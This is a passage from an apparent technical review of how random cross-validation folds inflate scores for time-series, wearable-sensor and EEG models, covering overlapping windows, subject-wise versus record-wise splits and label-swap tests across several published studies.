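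The test can mislead in both short and very long series. With 100 residuals and 24 lags, Q must exceed 36.4 to be significant. A correlation of 0.2 at lag 1, and none elsewhere, raises the average Q from 24 to only about 28, so the test will usually miss it. In very long series, the test flags correlations too small to matter.

More importantly, the test can pass because of a leak. If the sensor warms ever more slowly, the model that sees only temperature will always find the closest temperature in the next reading. In leave-one-out, the model copies that reading, so its error is x(t) − x(t + 1). These errors have an autocorrelation of only −0.05 at lag 1, and closer to zero at longer lags. With 200 readings, the test would usually pass, even though R² drops from 0.8 in cross-validation to −1 on a fresh recording. The errors on the fresh recording have an autocorrelation of 0.9, which copying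 a neighbour removes in the folds. A clean Ljung–Box result is therefore reassuring only for a model whose inputs are the past values of the series it predicts.

### Series that change over time

The forecasting result also requires a stationary series, and the residual test does not reliably check for this. Suppose a series rises by exactly 1 at each step, from 1 to 1,000, and a nearest-neighbour model uses the previous value as its input. In random folds, the model nearly always finds a training row one step away and misses by about 1. A hundred steps after the end of the training data, the closest row is the last one, so the model predicts 1,000 when the answer is 1,100. Decision trees have the same limitation, because they cannot predict values outside the range of their training answers.

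The remedy here is to predict the change from one value to the next, which is always 1. More generally, Hewamalage and colleagues say that k-fold becomes valid again for purely autoregressive models if a transformation makes the series stationary, for instance by removing a predictable trend or seasonal pattern. When the process is changing gradually, they recommend testing at the end of the series, since the latest data may already reflect the change. No way of splitting the data can account for a sudden future break unlike any in the past, so even forward validation would then grossly underestimate the error.

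Some forecasting methods, such as exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks, cannot use random folds because they carry an internal state from one step to the next, and random folds leave gaps in the series. A purely autoregressive model of order p has no such state. If its errors are uncorrelated, predicting a missing value in the middle of the series is the same task as predicting the next value, because both use only the p preceding values.

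### Why the result does not cover windows with a shared label

A classifier that labels a window "walking" or "sad film" takes features of a sensor signal as inputs and predicts a label that doesn't come from that signal. It is therefore not an autoregression, and it doesn't meet even the looser rule in the R-bloggers post.

Each row of a forecasting data set also has fresh noise, whereas all windows in a trial share one label. Suppose two equally common classes are coded as 0 and 1, and the features contain no information about the class. The best prediction is then 1/2 for every window. The error is +1/2 for every window in a class 1 trial and −1/2 for every window in a class 0 trial, so errors within a trial are perfectly correlated. Informative features make the errors smaller, but the part of a trial's label they don't explain still affects all its windows.

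A forecaster can fix correlated errors by adding lagged values to the model. The equivalent for a classifier would be to give it the true label of the previous window. This would remove almost all of its errors, but a device in use wouldn't have that label. Adding more sensor features may help if they carry information about the class, but features that only identify the trial make the leak worse.

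Outside variables can also invalidate the result for forecasting models. If temperature indicates the position in time, a flexible model can use it to find the row just after the held-out one. That row has the held-out value among its inputs, and its target is correlated with that value. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore restrict their advice to models without outside variables.

### A split for each use

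Even when errors are correlated, the model's intended use can justify random folds. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) state that the relation between training and test data should mimic the relation between the training data and the data the model will meet in use. They wrote the paper to criticise random splitting, but the same principle can also support it. If a model fills gaps in a record and will always have data from just before and just after each gap, a test that removes those data is too hard.

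| Intended use | What the model will have | Matching split |
|---|---|---|
| Fill gaps in a recording | Data from before and after each gap | Random folds for isolated missing points; held-out blocks for longer gaps |
| Predict a later time in the same recording | Earlier data only | Forward validation, with a gap as long as the lead time |
| Work on a new recording from a known person or device | Other recordings from that person or device | Hold out whole recordings |
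| Work on a new person | Recordings from other people | Grouped cross-validation by person |

Saeb and colleagues add that if a model has to work at a new clinic, the test set should consist of whole clinics.

Filling gaps is the only use in the table that calls for random folds, and it does so only when the missing readings are isolated. In the pure-noise example, copying the nearest reading gives an R² of 0.8 when single readings are missing. If the sensor drops out for 20 readings at a time, the nearest surviving reading is up to ten steps away, and the average R² over the gap falls to 0.17. To estimate accuracy over gaps of this length, the analyst has to hold out stretches of 20 readings.

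Random folds are less suitable for half-overlapping windows. A sensor failure during one window would also damage the windows on either side, but random folds usually leave at least one of these neighbors intact in the training set, so the score is for a gap that could not occur.

Random folds match the intended use when a model must fill in missing labels in a complete recording. Suppose a researcher labels a random 80% of the windows by hand and wants a model to label the other 20%. Five random folds reproduce that situation, including the samples that training and test windows share. If the researcher labels only 5% by hand, the unlabelled windows will have far fewer labelled neighbours, and the five-fold score will overstate the model's accuracy.

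### Splitting by record or by person

The best-known dispute over intended use concerns medical data from phones and wearable sensors. Saeb and colleagues compared random folds, which they call "record-wise" cross-validation, with folds grouped by person, which they call "subject-wise". They trained a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees) on the smartphone activity data described earlier, which has 10,299 windows from 30 people. They repeated the comparison 100 times with different numbers of people and folds. The record-wise error was 2% with only two people and hardly changed as they added more. The subject-wise error was 27% with two people and two folds, fell to 9% with 30 people, and levelled off around 7% with 30 folds.

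With two people, subject-wise cross-validation trains on one and tests on the other, so the 27% is partly due to training on only one person's data. The fairer comparison is 2% against 7%. The record-wise score benefits because the training and test sets contain the same people, and also because their windows overlap and so share samples.

Saeb and colleagues used a simulation to compare the error estimates from subject-wise and record-wise cross-validation with the error on new people. They generated 4 to 32 artificial patients and healthy people, with 100 records each, and varied how much people differed from one another for reasons unrelated to the disease. They then tested each trained model on ten new artificial people. The subject-wise estimate was close to the error on the new people, while the record-wise estimate was far too low. This gap shrank as the number of people grew, because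 the model had more trouble telling them apart, but it was still present at 32.

Disagreement during the peer review led to a separate article, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Max Little, one of the reviewers, defends record-wise splitting with a model in which records cluster by person but are still independent. Each record is generated by picking a person at random and then drawing one record from that person. Every record comes from the same process and no draw affects another, so the records are i.i.d. and random folds are valid. Subject-wise splitting puts different people in the training and test sets, so the two sets no longer have the same distribution.

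To support this, Little uses a data set of speech recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. Successive records from the same person had an average absolute correlation of only 0.06. For one feature, each person's values had a detectably different distribution from everyone else's. Little concludes that the records are effectively independent, and that the real fault in the criticised studies is confounding, where the model identifies the person instead of the disease. Changing the split does not remove confounding. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can separate the two groups by age, and subject-wise cross-validation will not reveal it.

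The lottery argument is valid, but it assumes a kind of sampling that studies do not use. In a city of a million people, 10,299 lottery draws would come from about 10,250 different people, whereas the phone data came from 30. The lottery describes the phone data only if every ticket belongs to one of those 30 people, and the score then predicts accuracy on further records from them. That accuracy is legitimate to estimate, but it is not the accuracy on a new patient.

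The 0.06 does not settle the matter either. Correlation between successive records measures whether a person who is above their own average now was also above it last time. It doesn't measure the average itself, which all of a person's records share. Suppose each record is a fixed personal offset plus independent noise, and the offset and noise have equal variances. Successive records within a person then have zero correlation, but across the population, two records from the same person have a correlation of 0.5. Little therefore uses "independent" to mean independent once you know who the person is, while Saeb and colleagues use it to mean independent when you don't know.

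Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, expresses the difference mathematically. If the model will be used on new people, the error to estimate is an average over people, so all of a person's data must go on one side of the split. If the model will predict a known patient's future, the error to estimate is conditional on that patient, whose data should appear on both sides, with later measurements in the test set. In his view, when the clinical application is clear, the intended use should determine the split. But he agrees with Little that changing the split can measure the effect of a confound but cannot remove it.

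In their reply, Saeb and colleagues point out that record-wise cross-validation on a small group of people would let a model "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of a person's nose. They also reject it for predicting a known patient's future, because a random split trains the model on records from after the time it is predicting. They concede that subject-wise scores can also be too high when researchers repeatedly adjust a model against the same small group. They maintain their position on the central question and offer to bet against the shares of any start-up that relies on record-wise scores.

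Saeb and colleagues have the stronger argument about diagnosis. Little's most useful suggestion still holds, however, which is to run both splits and treat a large difference between the results as a sign that the model may be identifying people. The difference won't show what the model uses to identify them, but it gives the researcher a reason to investigate.

### Do papers claim to interpolate?

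Recent critics of random folds accept the argument from purpose. Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, an audit of models that predict the flight of small drones, grants that random folds may sometimes estimate interpolation, meaning prediction within recordings that also supplied training data. A score valid for that purpose can still be misleading about a new flight. Shulman would therefore allow a benchmark to publish separate scores for, say, interpolation, a new repetition of a known manoeuvre and an unfamiliar type of trajectory, as long as each is labelled with what it measures.

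Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, likewise say that no validation method is best for every purpose, and that the unit an analyst holds out must match what will be new when the model is used. They also warn that repeating a random split many times can give nearly the same score each time even when the split is wrong for the question. Repetition then gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. For a claim about new people, 600 EEG windows from 30 people count as 30 independent units.

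Critics of this defence reply that authors seldom claim to be interpolating. Saeb and colleagues provide some evidence in a review of studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. Of the first 200 papers they screened by title and abstract, they excluded only one for building personal models, which train and test on each individual separately. After further exclusions, 62 papers remained, all with models meant to apply across people, and 28 of them (45%) had split their data by record. Splitting by record does not match that use, so the defence does not apply to those 28 papers.

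The median error was 5.6% in the record-wise papers that reported a usable figure and 13% in the subject-wise ones. The papers studied different problems, so the split may not account for the whole difference. Record-wise papers had a median of 9 citations and subject-wise papers had 10.5, so other researchers do not seem to have discounted papers for reporting record-wise scores.

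## How much overlapping windows inflate scores

Experiments that use the same data throughout and change only the overlap or the split are a better way to measure how much overlap inflates a score than comparing the median errors of record-wise and subject-wise papers, which studied different problems. In the few experiments that can separate the effect of overlap, it accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of the drop in score between random folds and testing on new people. The rest remains even when training and test windows share no samples.

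### Overlap in activity recognition

Researchers who recognise activities from wearable sensors had usually treated the score on people already in the training data as an upper limit on a system's performance. In *Let's (not) stick together*, Hammerla and Plötz showed that this assumption fails under random folds. Their alternative, "meta-segmented cross validation", keeps runs of neighbouring segments in the same fold. The same person can still appear in both training and test data, so the drop in scores they found probably came from splitting up fewer neighbouring segments, not from testing on unfamiliar people.

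Most later comparisons changed two things at once, whether training and test windows overlapped and whether they came from the same people. *A Quantitative Comparison of Overlapping and Non-Overlapping Sliding Windows* (Dehghani, Sarbishei and colleagues, 2019) cites a study by Tapia and colleagues of 21 people doing 30 gym activities. With overlapping windows, a decision tree was 94.6% accurate when the same people were in the training and test sets, and 56.3% accurate on new people. We can't tell from those two numbers alone how much of the 38-point gap came from the overlap.

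Dehghani and colleagues therefore tested both overlapping and separate windows, each with random folds and with held-out people. They used two public data sets, one of 17 people doing 33 fitness activities while wearing nine motion sensors, and one of 94 people exercising with a single sensor on the forearm. Windows lasted from 0.25 to 7 seconds. Overlapping windows started every 0.2 seconds, so a one-second window shared 80% of its samples with the next and a five-second window shared 96%. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of true cases found.

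The table gives average results for the two more flexible classifiers, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method that takes a vote among the three closest training windows. Each range covers the results from three sets of features.

| | 17 people | 94 people |
|---|---|---|
| Change from adding overlap, random folds | +8% to +10% | +9% to +13% |
| Change from adding overlap, new people | −4% to −1% | +1% to +2% |
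| Drop from random folds to new people, separate windows | 10% | 11% |
| Drop from random folds to new people, overlapping windows | 16% | 21% |

Almost all of the gain from overlap under random folds came from test windows that shared samples with training windows. Overlap also made the data in these experiments about nine times larger, which could raise scores without any leakage. But scores on new people hardly rose, as they should have if the classifiers had learned much about the activities from the extra windows.

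The other two classifiers gained about 1% or less from overlap, even under random folds. One of them, the nearest-centroid method, reduces each activity to the average of its training windows, and a near-copy of the test window barely changes that average. The nearest-neighbour method instead labels a window by a vote of its three nearest neighbours, which can all be near-copies because a five-second window in mid-recording shares samples with 48 others. The covariance term predicts this difference between flexible and simple models.

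A neural network was a partial exception. Dehghani and colleagues trained one on five-second windows from the 94 people and tested it on new people. The network processed the same total number of training examples with and without overlap. Overlap raised the share of jumping jacks it recognised from 76% to 80%, but slightly lowered the share of running. So overlapping windows may have some value as training data for a network, though much less than the gains under random folds suggest.

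### Choosing a window length

Overlap also changed which window length looked best. In *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*, an earlier paper on the 17-person data, Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019) found that nearest-neighbour and decision-tree scores fell as separate windows got longer, but rose with window length when the windows overlapped and the folds were random. The step between overlapping windows stayed at 0.2 seconds, so longer windows also overlapped more.

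Longer windows lowered scores on new people, with or without overlap. Using the richest features, the nearest-neighbour method scored 89.0% with one-second windows and 77.7% with seven-second windows when the windows overlapped, and 88.8% and 78.7% when they did not. An analyst who tuned the window length on random folds with overlap would tend to choose long windows, and could lose as much as 11 points on new people. Longer windows do sometimes help, though. Among the 94 people, lengthening overlapping windows from one second to seven raised the decision tree's score on new people from 69.3% to 75.5%.

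### Re-runs that change several things at once

Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023), in *Too Good To Be True*, trained the same type of model on the same windows, once with a random split and once with a grouped split. They used a random forest for the smart home data. For the two wearable data sets, they used graph neural networks, which treat each sensor channel as a node in a graph. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each activity, so rare activities count as much as common ones.

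| Data set | Window overlap | Balanced accuracy, random split | Balanced accuracy, grouped split | What the grouped split held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan (smart home) | 97% | 92.9% | 60.1% | Whole dates |
| PAMAP2 (wearable sensors) | 80% | 90.9% | 85.5% | Two of nine people |
| MHEALTH (wearable sensors) | 50% | 97.6% | 85.5% | Two of ten people |

Accuracy fell in every case, but more overlap did not always mean a larger drop. PAMAP2 had much more overlap than MHEALTH but lost less than half as many points. Each dataset had only two test subjects, so the difference could easily come from who those people were.

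Tello and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for blaming such drops entirely on differences between people. But their own experiments on the wearable data sets can't separate this cause from overlapping windows, because the grouped split removes both the samples and the people that the training and test sets had in common.

The smart-home result is more informative because all the data came from one home, so the 33-point drop cannot be due to testing on a new household. Each window held 30 consecutive sensor events, mostly from motion detectors, and took its label from the last one. The next window started one event later and shared 29 of the 30, so a test window and its neighbour in training usually belonged to the same episode of the same activity. The model recognised morning and evening medicine-taking more than 72% of the time under the random split, but less than 23% on held-out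 dates. These two activities happened in the same room and set off the same sensors, so little in the signal distinguished them except each window's resemblance to its neighbours.

Even here, overlap is only part of the explanation. Holding out whole dates also removes from training the windows from the same episode or day that share no events with the test window. Keeping each episode together but leaving that day's other episodes in training would have separated the two effects.

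### Changing the step in the mine

Platte and colleagues varied the overlap between windows over a very large number of training runs on their recordings from a former silver mine. Two people had made eleven walks there with phones that took 50 samples a second. The model, an LSTM (a type of recurrent neural network), assigned each window to one of 95 classes. Most classes combined a stretch of tunnel about 25 metres long with a walking direction. A window of 700 samples lasts 14 seconds, in which a person walks 15 to 20 metres.

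Across 1,306 runs with a random split, precision tended to be higher when windows overlapped more (rank correlation 0.39). In a second mine, the correlation was 0.18 across 1,185 runs, all with overlaps of at least 99%. Settings such as network size also varied between runs, so Platte and colleagues then compared runs that differed only in the step between windows.

| Change in step | Overlap for a 700-sample window | Median loss in precision | Matched pairs |
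|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | 99.7% to 97.1% | 0.042 | 43 |
| 2 to 100 | 99.7% to 85.7% | 0.256 | 14 |

The loss of 0.256 may not come entirely from removing overlap, because a larger step also leaves fewer windows to train on. Platte and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes the two effects. They estimate the effect of a smaller training set from runs that held out a phone or a person, where training and test windows share no samples. In those runs, increasing the step from 1 to 2 changed the median by only about 0.01. Halving the number of windows therefore matters little, but increasing the step from 2 to 100 divides the number by 50, and they have no comparable runs for that change.

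The recordings contain about 800,000 samples in 110 unbroken sequences. That is enough for roughly 364,000 windows of 700 samples at a step of 2, but only about 7,300 at a step of 100, an average of 77 per class before any are set aside for testing. Fewer windows also mean fewer adjustments to the network in each pass through the data. Training stopped after ten passes without improvement, so some of the networks may have stopped too early.

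Another reason to doubt that lost overlap explains most of the 0.256 is that neighbouring 700-sample windows still share 600 samples at a step of 100. If 80% of the windows go into training at random, 96% of test windows still have at least one adjacent window in the training set, though these near-copies are less exact than before. The 0.256 is best read as an upper bound on the effect of reducing overlap from 99.7% to 85.7%, and it does not measure the effect of removing the remaining 85.7%. Repeating the change in step from 2 to 100 with a person held out would show how much of the drop is due to the smaller training set.

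The random split was also a poor guide for choosing a model. Of the 112 configurations that Platte and colleagues trained under all three splits, 83 scored above 0.95 on the random split. Among these 83, a higher rank on the random split went with a lower rank on a new phone (a correlation of −0.56) and on a new phone and person (−0.65).

The phone's tilt was probably one cause. Platte and colleagues added roll, pitch and yaw to the three components of the magnetic field. In the silver mine, this raised median precision by 0.167 under the random split, but lowered it by 0.087 on a new phone and by 0.049 when both the phone and the person were new. How someone holds a phone is only weakly related to where they are, but it can identify the walk. If a model can identify both the walk and the moment, it can copy the location from a neighbouring training window.

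They also returned to the mine after 34 months with a newer phone and retested the old models without retraining them. The configurations with a median precision of 0.992 on the random split now had a median of 0.333 on the 42 classes still accessible. Part of this drop comes from the labels, because someone had removed the markers and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions.

### Forecasting rows built before the split

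Albelali and Ahmed (2025) report in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* that leakage changed the error of ten-fold cross-validation by up to 20.5%. They trained an LSTM on 1,462 days of weather records to predict daily mean temperature from ten earlier days. In the leaky version, they cut the whole series into rows of inputs and answers before dividing the rows into folds, so rows on either side of a boundary shared days. In the clean version, they divided the series first and built rows separately within each part.

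The percentage is

RMSE Gain = 100 × (clean error − leaky error) / clean error,

where the error is the root mean squared error, in degrees. When predicting three days ahead, the clean error was 2.89 and the leaky error 2.30, so the leaky error was 20.5% lower. Put the other way round, the clean error was 26% higher than the leaky one. The figure is a relative change in error, not a number of accuracy points, and it can't be compared directly with the drops in activity recognition.

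It also does not measure the effect of random folds. Albelali and Ahmed state that they did not shuffle the data in ten-fold cross-validation, so each test set was an unbroken stretch of time, and only test rows near the boundaries could share days with training rows. A row that predicts three days ahead spans 13 days, so 12 rows on each side of a boundary are affected, or about 15% of all test rows. Even if the model had predicted all of these perfectly, and they were no harder than the others, the overall error would have fallen by only about 8%.

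Something besides shared days must therefore have contributed to the 20.5%, possibly unstable training. In the leaky version, the error was lower two days ahead (1.68) than one day ahead (1.86), although the later day should be harder to predict. The clean runs for two days ahead also varied far more than the leaky ones, with a standard deviation of 0.47 compared with 0.01.

The smaller figures are more believable. For forecasts one day ahead, the ten-fold error was lower in the leaky version by 4.8% with three days of input, 7.2% with seven and 3.7% with ten. With a single split into the first 80% and the last 20% of the series, which has only one boundary, the difference ranged from −2.5% to +2.6%. Given Bergmeir's exception, one would also expect small differences for one-day forecasts, since the model sees only past values of the series. The exception is less reassuring for forecasts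 several days ahead, because consecutive forecasts miss some of the same unexpected changes and their errors are correlated.

Albelali and Ahmed may also have some evidence on shuffling. With 50 passes through the data, the ten-fold error was 1.67 in runs labelled "random" and 1.85 in runs labelled "sequential", a difference of about 10%. But they say the ten-fold runs were unshuffled, which conflicts with the "random" label, so it is unclear what the comparison measured.

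### Removing overlap, then the recording, then the person

The clearest separation comes from *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (Subramanian, 2026). It uses 306 recordings of the forces under the feet of 165 people as they walked, some of whom had Parkinson's disease. The model takes 1.28 seconds of the signal as input, skips 0.16 seconds and predicts the next 0.32 seconds. A new window starts every 0.64 seconds, so consecutive inputs overlap by half. Including the skipped and predicted parts, each window spans 176 samples and shares 112 of them (64%) with the next.

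Subramanian compared a random split with two stricter ones. The blocked split divides each recording into unbroken stretches with a gap of 352 samples between them, so training and test windows share no samples but still come from the same recordings. The grouped split tests on people left out of training. The table shows squared error divided by the variance of the training data, so lower is better.

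| Model | Random windows | Blocked, 352-sample gap | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU (a recurrent network) | 0.1227 | 0.1393 | 0.1961 |
| Transformer | 0.1442 | 0.1598 | 0.1763 |
| MLP (a plain feed-forward network) | 0.1460 | 0.1572 | 0.1755 |
| Ridge regression (a linear model) | 0.2170 | 0.2250 | 0.2458 |
| Repeating the last value | 2.9220 | 2.9213 | 2.9319 |

The last row is a control, a rule that repeats the last observed value. It isn't fitted to the training data, so a leak can't lower its error. That error is almost the same in all three columns, which suggests that the test windows were about equally difficult under each split.

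The learned models' error was 0.008 to 0.017 higher with the blocked split than with the random one. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Subramanian gives no confidence intervals for these increases. But when Subramanian repeated the new-people test with three runs per network, the standard deviation for these three networks was about 0.002 or less, so differences of 0.011 to 0.017 are unlikely to be chance variation in training.

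Testing on new people instead of using the blocked split raised the error by 0.057 for the GRU (95% interval 0.047 to 0.067), 0.021 for ridge regression (0.014 to 0.029), 0.018 for the MLP (0.013 to 0.024) and 0.017 for the Transformer (0.012 to 0.022).

This second step removes both the familiar recording and the familiar person. To separate the two effects, Subramanian used the 54 people who had at least two recordings and tested on a recording absent from training. The GRU's error was 0.156 when training included another recording of the same person and 0.218 when it did not, a difference of 0.062 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.084). For the other three learned models, the difference was between 0.023 and 0.025. These differences are at least as large as those between the blocked split and new people, so familiarity with the person could account for most or all of the second step. The match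 is only suggestive, because the second step was measured on 165 people and this test covers 54. A person's recordings may also share conditions, such as the measurement protocol, that are unrelated to how that person walks.

The GRU had the lowest error under the random split and stayed ahead after Subramanian removed the overlap, but it had the highest error of the three neural networks on new people. An analyst who had only switched to separate windows, or added a gap, would still have chosen the wrong network for new patients.

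### How much of each drop comes from overlap

For each study, the table divides the drop in score from random folds to the strictest split into the part due to overlap and the rest. For Dehghani and colleagues, the part due to overlap is the drop with overlapping windows minus the drop with non-overlapping ones. For Subramanian, it is the drop from random windows to blocked ones.

| Study | Total drop | Part due to overlap | Remainder |
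|---|---|---|---|
| Dehghani and colleagues, 17 people | 16% | 6% | 10% |
| Dehghani and colleagues, 94 people | 21% | 10% | 11% |
| Subramanian, GRU | 0.073 | 0.017 (23%) | 0.057 (77%) |
| Subramanian, ridge regression | 0.029 | 0.008 (28%) | 0.021 (72%) |
| Subramanian, MLP | 0.030 | 0.011 (38%) | 0.018 (62%) |
| Subramanian, Transformer | 0.032 | 0.016 (49%) | 0.017 (51%) |
| Tello and colleagues, PAMAP2 | 5.4 points | Not separable from new people | |
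| Tello and colleagues, MHEALTH | 12.2 points | Not separable from new people | |
| Tello and colleagues, Milan | 32.9 points | Not separable from new dates | |
| Platte and colleagues, new phone and person | 0.413 | Not separable from new phone and person | |

In the studies where the drop can be split by cause, overlap accounts for 23% to 49% of it. The figure for the 17 people is the least certain because the published averages are inconsistent. Adding overlap raised scores by about 9% under random folds and lowered them by about 2% on new people, so the part due to overlap would be closer to 11% than 6%.

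The gait figures probably overstate the effect of overlap. A gap of 176 samples would have been enough to keep training and test windows from sharing samples. Subramanian's gap is twice as long, so it also removes the closest windows that share no samples with the test set, and it leaves slightly less data for training. The gait models forecast a signal that keeps changing, whereas neighbouring windows in activity recognition usually have the same label, so overlap could matter more for classifiers, especially with steps as small as those in the mine.

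Testing on new people explains only part of the remainder. When Dehghani and colleagues used non-overlapping windows, random folds still scored 10% to 11% higher than tests on new people. Many of those windows came from the same minute of the same exercise.

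## How much correlation inflates scores when windows do not overlap

Two windows from the same minute of exercise can resemble each other even if they share no samples. Researchers have measured how much this resemblance inflates scores by cutting recordings into windows that do not overlap and comparing random folds with stricter tests. They found inflation of zero to about 45 percentage points. It is largest when one label lasts a long time, when the real signal is weak, and when the model is flexible enough to learn features specific to each stretch of the recording.

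Most of these measurements come from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. According to *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026), trials recorded close together share slow drifts, changes in impedance (roughly, the electrical resistance between electrode and skin) and the brain's background state.

### Swapping the labels of whole trials

One way to isolate the effect of correlation is to remove the real differences between classes and keep everything else. White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, did this with SEED, a public data set in which 15 people watched film clips chosen to be positive, neutral or negative. They took four clips of each kind, trimmed each to 185 seconds and cut it into 185 one-second windows. Then, for each pair of emotions, they swapped the labels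 of half the clips in each class, changing all the windows of a clip together. The two classes no longer differed in emotion, but a classifier could still score well by recognising the clip.

The table shows the average accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier at telling negative clips from neutral ones. Guessing would score 50%.

| Labels | Folds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | Random | 90.9% |
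| Swapped by clip | Random | 92.1% |
| Swapped by window | Random | 50.1% |
| True | Whole clips held out | 51.7% |
| Swapped by clip | Whole clips held out | 48.2% |

The classifier scored slightly higher with meaningless labels than with true ones, so the 90.9% is not evidence that it can tell the two emotions apart. When White and Power instead swapped the labels of individual windows, windows from one clip no longer shared a label and accuracy fell to chance. The leak therefore depends on the shared label. With four random folds, the training set contains about 138 other windows from the same clip as a given test window.

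Other pairs of emotions did contain a real signal. When separating positive from negative clips, the same classifier scored 80.2% on held-out clips and 97.0% under random folds. With labels swapped by clip, it still scored 91.5% under random folds.

Clips differ in content as well as in when they were shown, so the classifier might have recognised a clip by the brain's response to it. Xu, Wang and colleagues ruled this out in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) by recording from ten watermelons, each for more than an hour. They divided and labelled the recordings following the design of DEAP, a public data set in which 32 people each watched 40 one-minute music videos. A small neural network identified which of four classes a window belonged to with 88.7% accuracy under a random split. When Xu and colleagues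 held out whole stretches, accuracy was 24.7%, and chance was 25%. For recordings of people listening to speech, with equally arbitrary labels, accuracy was 74.4% under a random split and 25.3% with whole stretches held out.

Random k-fold cross-validation can inflate accuracy more when each trial is cut into more windows. Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, classified the real DEAP recordings as pleasant or unpleasant with a nearest-neighbour method. With one window per video, five random folds gave about 53% accuracy. Cutting each minute into six windows raised this to over 90%, and 60 windows raised it to nearly 100%. When whole videos were held out, accuracy stayed at about 52% regardless of the number of windows.

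White and Power also tested a nearest-neighbour classifier on one-second windows from DEAP, but it scored only 67% to 72% under random folds. The two teams defined the classes differently and used different features. Khan and colleagues computed the power in five frequency bands, while White and Power computed a related measure and kept only the 30 features most useful for separating the classes. That selection may have discarded features that identify the video. The amount of leakage can vary widely even when the recordings and window length are the same.

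### Trials of 5, 15 and 60 seconds

Swapped labels show that a leak exists but not what the true accuracy is. To compare random folds with a known accuracy, White and Power recorded 12 people reading, listening to speech or resting, in trials of 5, 15 or 60 seconds. They collected six minutes per task at each trial length and cut everything into five-second windows. Each trial length therefore gave 72 windows per task, with 1, 3 or 12 windows per trial.

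A five-second trial gives only one window, and the tasks came in random order, so neighbouring windows shared a label only by chance. Random folds cause no leak in that case, and White and Power used the resulting score as the true accuracy. The table shows their results averaged over three classifiers and four kinds of features.

| Task | Trial length | True accuracy (5-second trials) | Random folds | Whole trials held out | Random folds, labels swapped by trial |
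|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening or resting | 15 s | 63.6% | 66.1% | 63.0% | 54.1% |
| Listening or resting | 60 s | 63.6% | 73.9% | 56.6% | 68.7% |
| Reading or resting | 15 s | 92.5% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 55.0% |
| Reading or resting | 60 s | 92.5% | 91.9% | 87.5% | 68.7% |

In the hard task, classifying listening versus resting, random folds overstated accuracy by 2.5 points with 15-second trials and by 10.3 points with 60-second trials. They did not overstate it in the easy task. Holding out whole 60-second trials gave scores below the true accuracy in both tasks, perhaps because a model trained on a few long trials fits patterns specific to those trials.

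The 63.6% benchmark may be slightly too high for the 60-second trials, because every window in the five-second condition comes from just after a task begins, compared with one in twelve in the 60-second condition. If the brain's response to the start of a task makes the task easier to identify, random folds overstated accuracy by more than 10.3 points.

In White and Power's hard task with 60-second trials, random folds significantly overstated accuracy for 11 of the 12 combinations of classifier and features. Their text gives the range of overstatement as 7.9 to 12.1 percentage points, but the largest difference in their results falls outside that range. The nearest-neighbour classifier with band-power features scored 78.0% when the true accuracy was 62.8%, a difference of 15.2 points. That is 24% in relative terms, which is probably where the abstract's figure of "up to 25%" comes from.

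The abstract also reports that holding out whole trials understated accuracy by as much as 11%, but this figure is in percentage points. The text gives a range of 6.1 to 11.1 points for the significant understatements, though the same nearest-neighbour case was again slightly outside the range, at 11.3. The largest overstatement was therefore 15.2 points and the largest understatement 11.3 points, or 24% and 18% in relative terms.

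### A strong signal leaves less room

With 60-second trials and swapped labels, random folds scored 68.7% on both tasks, so the leak was equally strong in each, but it inflated the score only in the hard task. A small change to the earlier formula for trial signatures explains most of this difference.

As before, the model finds a test window's trial with probability q. When it fails, it now relies on what it has learned about the classes and is right with probability a, its accuracy on held-out trials. Then

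random-fold accuracy = q + (1 − q)·a,

and the inflation above a is q·(1 − a).

When the labels are swapped, a is 1/2, so the measured accuracy gives an estimate of q. For 60-second trials that accuracy is 68.7%, and solving 0.687 = q + (1 − q)/2 gives a q of about 0.37. With this value, the formula q + (1 − q)a predicts 72.8% for the hard task, where a is 0.566 and the measured accuracy is 73.9%. For the easy task, where a is 0.875, it predicts 92.2%, and the measured accuracy is 91.9%. For 15-second trials q is only about 0.08 to 0.10, and the formula is within half a point of the measured accuracy for both tasks.

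The formula describes a classifier only crudely, but it also fits the public SEED and DEAP data surprisingly well. White and Power report results for 18 combinations of data set, classifier and pair of emotions, and the formula is within two points of the random-fold score in every one.

If a model's accuracy on new trials is a, leakage can therefore raise its score by at most 1 − a. A model that is right 95% of the time on new trials can gain at most five percentage points, while one that is guessing between two equally likely classes can gain up to 50. The score can thus be inflated most when the signal is weak, which is also when researchers most need an accurate score, because they are often testing whether there is any signal at all.

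A reader can't tell from a high random-fold score which case applies. On SEED, a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 90.9% under random folds for a pair of emotions it could barely distinguish on held-out clips, and 97.0% for a pair it could distinguish fairly well. White and Power recommend reporting accuracy under random folds, accuracy with whole trials held out, and accuracy under random folds with labels swapped by trial. The last takes little computation and estimates q directly.

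### Flexible classifiers and longer blocks

The probability q also depends on the classifier. Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, compared four classifiers on EEG from 74 people in three data sets. Everyone did the n-back task, which involves watching a stream of digits or letters and responding when the current one matches the one n steps earlier. The task gets harder as n increases, and the classifiers had to distinguish two levels of difficulty. All windows lasted two seconds and did not overlap.

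Schroeder and colleagues arranged each person's data into three blocks, each containing every level of difficulty, and listed the classifiers in the order in which they expected them to overfit:

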